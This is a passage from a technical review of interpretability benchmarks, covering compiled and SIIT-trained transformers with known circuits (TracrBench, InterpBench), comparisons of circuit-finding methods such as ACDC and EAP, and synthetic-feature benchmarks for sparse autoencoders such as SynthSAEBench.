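Gupta and colleagues point out that compression does not change the model's structure, and that components that were completely zero stay in place. For example, the two idle layers of frac_prevs are still idle after compression.

### More programs and more compilers

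A benchmark needs many test systems, and writing RASP is slow because programmers must express familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar way. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 programs and their compiled transformers. They asked a version of GPT-4 to write the programs, got 49 correct ones, and wrote the rest themselves. They checked that each program compiled and ran, gave the right answers on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validation, converted into weights without errors, and still gave the right answers as a transformer. Most of the programs are easy, with 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest has 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

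In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks in RASP with up to five attempts at each, although it solved 96% in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected language models to improve at this. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that frontier language models can now read the rules of a game, devise a strategy and, without a compiler, write the weights of a small network that plays it. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also describes turning explanations into weights without a special language.

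Other compilers accept programs that Tracr cannot. *ALTA* (2024) introduced a language that allows loops, because its compiled transformers can repeat the same layer a number of times that depends on the input. The language still has limited support for numerical calculation and none for probabilities. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents software that compiles any Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that can in principle run any algorithm) into a transformer or a recurrent network. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also compiles Turing machines, up to a chosen length limit, into transformers that write out intermediate steps.

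Two more projects put compiled algorithms inside existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce a compiled model's internal representations, layer by layer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes a way to write exact circuits into pretrained weights without training. The surrounding network is a real language model, but researchers know the mechanism of only the part they added.

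A wider choice of programs does not make the weights more natural. In one of the game-playing networks, only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing finished methods but not for developing new ones, because a method that can interpret such sparse weights may fail on trained ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) used 30 TracrBench programs as plans for training more natural networks, but only eight of the trained networks passed the paper's checks.

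Thurnherr and Scheurer also argue that any method that works on trained transformers should work on compiled ones. If they are right, a method that fails on TracrBench won't work on trained transformers either. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might depend on properties that only trained models have. For example, a method for separating superposed features has nothing to separate in a compiled model.

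### Compiled models as answer keys

Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models, frac_prevs and a program that reverses lists, to test a circuit-finding method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, replacing the signal on one connection at a time. If the replacement barely affects the output, ACDC deletes the connection. Conmy and colleagues tried two kinds of replacement, zeros and signals from another input, on the compiled models and on three tasks in trained language models. The table gives the AUROC for finding the right connections.

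| Task | Replacing with zero | Replacing with another input's signal |
|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs (compiled) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Completing a function's documentation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both compiled circuits perfectly but did worse than with the other setting on the three language-model tasks. Someone choosing between the settings based on the compiled models would have picked the one that scored lower on language models. The language-model scores are less certain because their answer keys come from human analysis, but the result was the same on all three tasks.

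The zeros in a compiled model help explain ACDC's perfect score. A connection outside the circuit carries nothing that the receiving component uses, and often nothing at all, so replacing it with zero doesn't change the output. Even a tiny effect therefore identifies a true connection. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the frac_prevs and reversal circuits at any threshold above zero. In a trained network, almost every component writes something, so a method has to separate large effects from small ones.

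A much cruder method could exploit the same property. In frac_prevs, listing the layers with non-zero weights would identify the one MLP and the one attention layer that perform the computation. Checking which dimensions each component reads and writes would then show how they connect, without running the model. Success would not show how well the method could find a circuit in a trained network, where nearly all the weights are non-zero. Lindner and colleagues warn that methods may exploit the tidy layout of compiled models, and suggest rotating the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. Rotation would hide the labels but not the inactive components, which would still write only zeros.

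The low scores in the right-hand column have a different cause. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) traced the problem in frac_prevs to the connection between the input and the working attention head. The head uses this connection only to get the positions, which are the same in every input. Replacing the signal with one from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues included the connection in their answer key, so methods scored lower for omitting a connection that their own experiments could not detect.

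Miller and colleagues made a new answer key that lists only the connections that matter when the replacement comes from another input. All three methods in Conmy and colleagues' comparison then got perfect scores on both compiled models. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to score connections directly instead of inferring them from components, so the new key is not the only reason those two improved. Still, their result shows that knowing the full program and weights is not enough to determine which connections belong to the circuit. Researchers also have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task.

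*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that another method recovered the same two circuits perfectly. Once four methods have perfect scores, researchers can no longer use these two models to tell which is best. Gupta and colleagues therefore kept the compiled circuits as ground truth but trained new networks to implement them, so that the weights would look more like those of ordinary transformers.

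## Transformers trained to follow a given circuit

The method Gupta and colleagues used to train their networks was originally meant to improve models, not to test interpretability methods. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for tasks where people already know how the steps of a solution fit together and want a network to learn those steps.

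Researchers who analyse a network after training have to guess which of its parts correspond to which variables of a causal model. If they test the wrong guesses, they may miss real structure, as the Stanford AI Lab researchers point out. IIT also avoids this problem by fixing the correspondence first and training the network to fit it.

### Interchange intervention training

The first step is to choose a causal model of the task and assign its variables to components of the network. Training then applies the same interchange intervention to both. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and runs both models on the base, but gives one variable the value it would have on the source. The network's weights then change to bring its output closer to the causal model's. For a variable *V* of the causal model *C*, assigned to the components Π(*V*) of the network *N*, the loss is

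Σ Loss(IntInv(*C*, *b*, *s*, *V*), IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*))),

summed over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. IntInv(*C*, *b*, *s*, *V*) is the output of *C* on *b* when *V* has its value from *s*, and Loss is an ordinary measure of error. The update changes the weights through both of the network's runs: the one on the source, which produced the swapped activation, and the one on the base, which used it.

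Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. In the causal model, *V*₁ holds the first input and *V*₂ the second. The network has two hidden units, one assigned to each variable:

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂.

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four input pairs. If the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and *h*₁ is taken from the source, the causal model gets a 1 from each input and outputs "true". The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs "false".

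The two models disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps, so the network's *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which they agree, is 81.25%. A single IIT update raises it to 100%. The two main weights rise by about 0.05, the −1 becomes −0.95, and the units count slightly more towards the output. The swap that failed now gives about 0.13, so the network's answer is "true".

If the loss reaches zero, the network must respond to these swaps as the causal model does. Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on a vision task, a navigation task and a task about the logical relation between sentences. On all three, it beat the alternatives they tried, which used the same causal models to create extra training data or targets.

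### Components outside the circuit

The guarantee from interchange intervention training (IIT) covers only the components that have a variable assigned to them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-component network that should compute 3*x* + 2. Only one component belongs to the circuit, but the other two can still influence the output, even if the network makes no mistakes and passes every IIT test.

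For example, suppose component A computes 3*x* + 2, B computes *x*, C computes −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. Only A belongs to the circuit. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and some activations come from a run on a source input of 2.

| Activations from the source | A | B | C | Output | Output if only A mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
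| A | 8 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 | 5 |

IIT checks only the first two rows, where B and C cancel out. The third row shows that B does affect the output. A benchmark built from this network would penalize a method for correctly reporting B.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to close the gap, also swaps the activations of components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the answer. If *U* is such a component and *y*(*b*) is the correct output for the base, the extra loss is

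Σ Loss(*y*(*b*), IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, *U*)).

The training loop updates the weights three times for each batch of input pairs. The first update uses the IIT loss for a randomly chosen variable of the causal model. The second uses the strictness loss for a randomly chosen component outside the circuit. The third uses the ordinary error on the base input with no intervention, so that the network also learns the task.

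There is a trade-off between the two kinds of intervention. In a test on four tasks, giving the strictness loss too little weight left components outside the circuit with more influence, while giving it too much made the network follow the causal model less closely. The strictness loss also does not penalize a component outside the circuit for adding the same amount to every output, because replacing a constant with an identical one changes nothing.

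### InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 models trained in this way. For 85 of them, the causal model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program, and its attention heads and MLPs are the variables. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. Each compiled MLP corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the trained network, and each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The trained networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some trained heads have no compiled counterpart.

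The remaining model does indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, with the recipient's name. Its circuit is a simplified version of the one researchers had described in GPT-2 Small. The first step finds the name that occurs twice, the second passes it on, and the third raises the score of every other name. Each step occupies a whole layer of the six-layer network.

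Gupta and colleagues evaluated the sentence model and 16 of the program-based models, and added the other 69 program-based models later. They trained the 16 until both kinds of swap always gave the required output on a separate set of inputs. This usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

To check the training, they measured each component's effect, meaning how often the network's answer becomes wrong when that component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input. On seven randomly chosen tasks, components outside the circuit had little effect in the compiled and SIIT models but consistently large effects in models trained with plain IIT. Across all 16 SIIT models, the largest effect of an outside component was 9%, and most outside components had no effect. In 11 of the 16, replacing the activation of any component in the circuit changed practically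 every answer.

The same measurement separates circuit components from the others much less clearly in GPT-2 Small. Components in the published circuit for the sentence task had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for the others, and some of the others had larger effects than some circuit members. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which had an effect of 99.9% and which the published analysis did not study.

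In the InterpBench model that copies its input unchanged, at least one component of the official circuit has no measurable effect. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the original ground-truth circuit for frac_prevs.

Gupta and colleagues also checked in two ways whether SIIT models resemble ordinary ones. They trained small transformers on the same tasks without imposing a circuit. The first check used ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time. They ran it at various thresholds, replaced whatever it rejected with average activations, and measured the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies of the SIIT models had a correlation of 0.80 with those of the ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models.

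The second check compared the weight distributions of the models for frac_prevs. The distance from the ordinary weights, measured by KL divergence (0 for identical distributions), was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one.

SIIT models are therefore much closer to ordinary networks than compiled models are. Plain IIT models were slightly closer, at 0.86 and 0.12, although Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret. But the ordinary networks in these checks are as small as the SIIT models and learned the same simple tasks, so the checks are little evidence that SIIT models resemble language models.

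### Ranking the methods

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare ACDC with four other circuit-finding methods. Two are versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to choose which parts of the model to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. One version selects components and the other selects edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once instead of testing each one. EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several points between two inputs, so the estimate depends less on the gradient at a single point.

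Each method's score is its AUROC for edges. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

| ACDC compared with | *p*-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
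| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. Conmy and colleagues had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good on a handful of tasks, most of which used circuits from human analysis as the ground truth. Part of ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing here may come from the scoring. The component version never chooses edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as chosen whenever both of its ends were, which can add edges that the method had no way to reject.

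The other two comparisons are less decisive. ACDC's lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but tiny. The test in the last row found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two methods are equally good on these tasks, but a test with only 16 tasks can easily miss a real difference. On one task, which asks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC.

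Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small. They suspect that training to 100% agreement caused this and put subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which both depend on gradients, at a disadvantage. When a network already assigns the right answer a probability near 1, small changes barely affect its output, so the gradient at that point is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Averaging gradients over several points would help, which fits the better result for integrated gradients. If they are right about the cause, part of the ranking reflects how they trained the test models and might not hold for a language model with larger gradients.

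Small gradients alone can't explain EAP's low AUROC. If they all shrank by the same factor, the ranking of the edges would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Shrinking could lower the AUROC only if it were uneven or made the gradients so small that rounding errors changed the ranking.

A later comparison also casts doubt on EAP's last place. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. Using every possible cut-off for EAP's scores, they got a median AUROC of 0.960 for plain EAP, compared with 0.855 and 0.848 for the two versions of subnetwork probing, which had ranked above EAP in the earlier study. ACDC scored 0.979 and EAP with integrated gradients 0.975. The two studies used different selections of models and turned scores into circuits differently. Tan and colleagues' curves also had far fewer points for subnetwork probing than for EAP, which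 may have lowered subnetwork probing's scores. Both studies support the view that ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients do well on models of this kind.

### Testing whether the circuit is really known

SIIT trains and checks its models with the same kind of intervention, so a fair test of the circuit needs a different one. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation changed almost nothing, but replacing it with zero sometimes changed a great deal. One of the 16 models subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. In that model, zeroing a component outside the circuit had a median effect of 75%, and for at least one component it changed every answer. In the frac_prevs model, the largest effect was 43%.

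Constant contributions could explain this. A swap leaves them unchanged but zeroing removes them, as with the position signal in the compiled frac_prevs model. A component that only adds a constant carries no information about the input, so one can reasonably argue for leaving it out of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

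Another result from Gupta and colleagues is harder to explain away. When they replaced all the components outside the circuit at once with their averages, which should leave the circuit to do the task alone, accuracy fell below 90% in nine of the 16 models, and to zero for frac_prevs. They used a strict standard, counting a numerical answer as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. But even with an allowance of 0.25, which is large for a fraction between 0 and 1, the frac_prevs model was right only 84% of the time.

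Replacing a component with its average output changes nothing if that output is the same on every input, so constant contributions do not easily explain this drop. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing many components at once pushes the activations into unfamiliar states, which can only happen if the components normally vary. Each component probably varies a little with the input, with effects that are negligible individually but add up.

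SIIT, as Gupta and colleagues first used it, could not prevent a network from using components outside the circuit, because it intervened on only one of them at a time. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) suspected that this would allow *backup behaviour*. For example, two heads outside the circuit might do the same job as a head inside it, and a later MLP might compare the three outputs and ignore any one that disagreed with the other two. Each outside head would then look irrelevant when swapped alone, even though the network was using both.

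To fix this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each outside component in the intervention with a probability of 50%, so that training covers both single components and many combinations, which are both necessary. In the 3*x* + 2 example, B and C appear to have no effect when swapped together, and only swapping them separately reveals their effect. They also combined the three losses into a single update. Gupta and colleagues had found that this made training worse, but it worked once the optimiser gave less weight to past updates.

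The 69 models later added to InterpBench use both changes. Their agreement with the causal model is at least 99.6% under either kind of swap. However, the published comparison of methods is based on the 16 older models.

Even in a perfect SIIT model, the circuit would be known only at the level of whole heads and MLPs. An attention head computes which positions to attend to and what to copy from them, and SIIT does not control how the head's computation is split between these two steps. The benchmark therefore counts a whole head as found if a method finds any part of it.

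Some of the tasks are also weak tests. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models then available and concluded that some did not work as intended and others only memorised answers. They judged five to be the most robust: frac_prevs, the bracket fractions, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens. Four of these five are among the nine models whose accuracy fell below 90% without the components outside the circuit. So for most of the tasks that demand the most real computation, the circuit alone fails to account for the network's behaviour.

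### Several circuits in one network

An InterpBench model performs a single task, so it has too few features to show much superposition. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on these models. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make better test models by training several known circuits into one transformer, with different circuits running through the same MLP. They hoped the MLP's neurons would become *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, as often happens in language models.

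Four tasks were designed, each with its own circuit. The first is to determine whether the brackets in a string balance, and the second is to determine whether the string has more opening than closing brackets. The third is to remove tokens that repeat the one immediately before, and the fourth is to remove any token that has already appeared. A label at the start of each input identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads.

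When an interchange intervention uses inputs from two different tasks, the network may have to apply one task's rules to the other's tokens. For example, if the label changes from a letter task to a bracket task, the network has to apply the bracket rules to a "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso had the causal model replace such tokens with random ones from the new task's vocabulary. The training data also needed care because a random string of brackets is almost always unbalanced, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "no".

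A balanced string passes two tests: reading from left to right, its closing brackets never outnumber its opening ones, and the totals are equal at the end. Anders and Garriga-Alonso added more balanced strings and more strings that fail exactly one test. With these strings, swapping the result of one test changes the answer more often. An intervention that rarely changes the answer does little to train the network to follow the circuit.

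Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time before they could check whether the neurons were polysemantic or train sparse autoencoders on the models. They also point out that if a sparse autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder could be at fault or SIIT could have failed to put those features where the causal model specifies. A benchmark can distinguish between such explanations only if someone has verified the planted mechanism without using the method under test.

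### Small circuits and repeated circuits

Most of InterpBench's circuits are very small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) labels the role of every component in 84 of them. These circuits have 163 components in total, an average of 1.94 each, with a range of 1 to 10. Of the 163 components, 120 are MLPs. Many of the programs apply one function to each number separately, such as doubling, squaring or cubing it, which a single MLP can do.

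Khan and colleagues used these labels to test whether language models can explain a circuit once someone has located it. Their agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the idea with interventions. It then assigns the component one of five roles and describes the whole task. With four language models, the agent chose the right role for 67% to 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would be right for 44% of them.

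The agents scored between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1 on their written descriptions of the components, and they described between 25% and 83% of the tasks correctly. An agent also sees example inputs and outputs, so it can name some tasks without looking inside the network, such as when every output is double its input. The component scores are therefore better evidence that the agent understood the mechanism.

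Because so many circuits are tiny, many are also identical. Tan and colleagues, who used the same 84 models to train a circuit finder, set aside 48 whose circuits duplicated those of eight others and one more because the released model was defective, leaving 35 distinct circuits. A method's average score over all of InterpBench would therefore depend heavily on how well it handles a few simple circuits.

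Tan and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn to recognise circuits from examples, instead of searching each new model from scratch. They used a graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes. For each edge in a transformer, it takes the activations on two contrasting inputs, along with the gradients, and predicts whether the edge belongs to the circuit. They trained it on 25 models with known circuits, including seven of the eight they had added from TracrBench, and tested it on 16 others. To prevent it from succeeding by memorising answers, they kept models with matching programs or circuits together in either the training set or the test set.

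The median AUROC on the 16 test models was 0.946. It was 0.926 when edges could not exchange information, so most of the performance came from looking at each edge by itself. SIIT may make this easier because it trains the components outside the circuit to have no effect when swapped. A finder trained on such models could learn to recognise traces of that training, which ordinary language models would not have. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to SIIT-trained models.

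The AUROC also makes the finder look more accurate than it is. In the typical test model, only 5.7% of edges belong to the circuit, so a method can rank most true edges above most false ones and still put many false ones near the top. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each proposed circuit to the size of the true one. The finder then had a median precision of 0.53 and a median recall of 0.46. ACDC had a median precision of 0.71 and a median recall of 0.56, without training on any known circuits.

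## Synthetic activations with known features

InterpBench specifies circuits only at the level of whole attention heads and MLPs, so it can't test whether a method finds the right features inside the activations. The main method for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, these directions are the features the language model uses. Nobody has a list of these features to check against, so researchers also train SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by adding up features they choose.

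An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a long list of numbers, one for each *latent*, most of which are zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent and adds these up in proportion to the numbers, which gives a reconstruction *â*. Training reduces

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λS*,

where *S* is a penalty for using many latents or large values, and *λ* sets its weight. Some designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest latents. Nothing in this formula refers to the true features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering them.

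### Making the activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a standard recipe. They draw which features are active, draw a strength for each active one, and add up the matching directions:

*c*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ · max(0, *μ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ) and *a* = Σ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*.

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and 0 if not, *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ set the average and spread of the feature's strength, and *ε*ᵢ is random noise. The feature's direction *d*ᵢ has length 1, and *b* is a constant.

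Take the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the first two are active with strengths 2 and 1, and *b* is zero. The activation is then

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).

Because the directions overlap, the strengths are hard to recover. Projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5 instead of 2, 1 and 0, so the second feature looks inactive.

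An SAE could also reconstruct this activation from the wrong directions. If it had learned the exact opposites of the three features, it could use two of them to get 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87), which is also (1.5, 0.87). Sparsity is supposed to favour the true directions. For example, when only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), which an SAE can reconstruct from one true direction but only from two of the opposite ones.

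Chanin and Garriga-Alonso create superposition by using more features than dimensions. They measure it by finding each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, then averaging these values across features. The average is 0 if all the feature directions are perpendicular, and it is 0.5 in the example.

One way to make synthetic features correlated is to draw a random number for each feature and activate the feature if its number is above a threshold. The threshold determines how often the feature is active. If the random numbers for two features tend to be high together, the features tend to be active together.

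The program creates a hierarchy by switching off any feature whose parent is inactive. "Golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", can also be mutually exclusive. If both come up, the program picks one at random. A feature's strength can rise and fall with its parent's.

### SynthSAEBench

The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A feature's similarity to its closest neighbor averages about 0.15. Of the features, 10,880 are organized into 128 hierarchies. The most common features are active on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about one in 2,000. About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

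They compute three main scores:

- *Variance explained* measures reconstruction and is 1 when it is perfect.
- *MCC* (mean correlation coefficient) measures whether the SAE has the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the total similarity as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.
- *F1* measures whether latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and combines precision and recall into one number.

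MCC ignores the sign of the similarity, so an SAE whose three directions are opposite to those in the example would get a perfect score of 1. Its F1 would be low, because the latent opposite the first feature stays off when that feature is active alone. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a similar problem when two features point in opposite directions. Since the encoder passes only positive values, a feature can count as recovered even though the matching latent has no causal effect.

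Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, the benchmark's documentation, gives the scores of five SAE designs. With an average of 25 active latents, they were as follows.

| SAE design | Variance explained | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Standard | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

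The standard SAE design penalises the total strength of the latents. JumpReLU switches off latents below a learned threshold, and BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of activations. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, using the first 128 latents, then the first 512, and so on, which encourages it to put general features in the earliest latents.

These results reproduce several findings from SAEs trained on language models. Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost equally well. Allowing more active latents raises recall but lowers precision. A logistic regression trained on the true labels reaches an F1 of 0.97 and is a better detector than even the best SAE.

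*Matching pursuit* picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. To see how overlap between features affects it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit uses the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

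In the three-feature example, matching pursuit with the true directions first subtracts 1.5 × (1, 0), leaving (0, 0.87). It then subtracts 0.75 times the second direction, leaving an error of length 0.43. If the second direction were (0, 1), which is not a true feature, the error would be zero. An SAE trained for reconstruction can therefore lower its error by replacing a true feature with a false one.

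Too few latents can have a similar effect. In the comments on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths. Its MCC was about 0.87, so part of the gap between the SAEs' scores and a perfect score of 1 comes from the reconstruction objective and the limited width rather than from encoder errors.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the match with known findings as evidence that scores on the benchmark carry over to language models. But they knew of these findings when they designed the benchmark, and they deliberately included the conditions that cause SAEs trouble. New SAE designs are a harder test of whether scores carry over. Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's language model, look for improvements on the benchmark, and it raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of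 the main changes, an encoder that refines its output over several steps, seemed to fail on real language models at the setting that worked on the benchmark. At gentler settings, any benefit was too small to separate from noise. Chanin suspects that Claude partly tuned the design to this one set of synthetic features.

### Sanity checks with as many latents as features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used simpler synthetic data, with no correlation or hierarchy among the features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

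When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

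In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the total error, so an SAE can do so and still reconstruct most activations well.

These figures are not directly comparable with the seemingly much better MCC of 0.75 to 0.79 that the same three designs got on SynthSAEBench, because the two studies measured different things on different data.

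| | SynthSAEBench | Sanity Checks, realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Average highest similarity between features | 0.15 | above 0.35 |
| Rarest features active on | 1 in 2,000 samples | 1 in 300,000 samples |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Recovery score | average similarity of 4,096 pairs | share of all true features recovered |

MCC leaves out the 12,288 features without a paired latent, most of them rare, while Korznikov and colleagues' percentage counts every feature. MCC is also an average, so partial matches contribute to it. A latent with a similarity of 0.75 adds 0.75 to the sum being averaged, but would not count as a match with a cut-off of 0.8.

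The features in Sanity Checks also overlap far more. The similarity of 0.35 in the table is expected for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that in a language model with roughly 2,000 dimensions, even with a billion features, each feature's highest similarity to another would average only about 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues chose a realistic ratio of latents to dimensions, but with only 100 dimensions, this made the features overlap more than is realistic.

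Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK had an average similarity of 0.32, compared with an MCC of 0.75 in Decode Research's results. Different averaging methods could explain much of this gap. If a quarter of the features had a similarity of 0.75 and the rest were at the chance level of 0.15, the average over all features would be 0.30. The SAEs probably differed too. TopK averaged 0.64, which is too high for 4,096 latents to reach with 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have used more latents. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both found that SAEs learn some common features fairly well, miss most of the rare ones, and can have similar reconstruction scores whether or not their latents are good.

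### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. One baseline had a decoder frozen at random directions, and another had a frozen random encoder. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

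They trained these SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To score interpretability, one language model described what activates a latent, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. *Sparse probing* measures how well one or a few latents identify a concept, such as a person's profession. *Causal editing* copies latent values, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output about the language spoken in Paris.

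For BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90, averaged over three runs. The table gives the other scores.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
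| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Trained SAEs usually outperform the baselines that Korznikov and colleagues tested, though often only slightly. Across 30 comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But those two scores come from different baselines, and neither baseline did as well on the other test.

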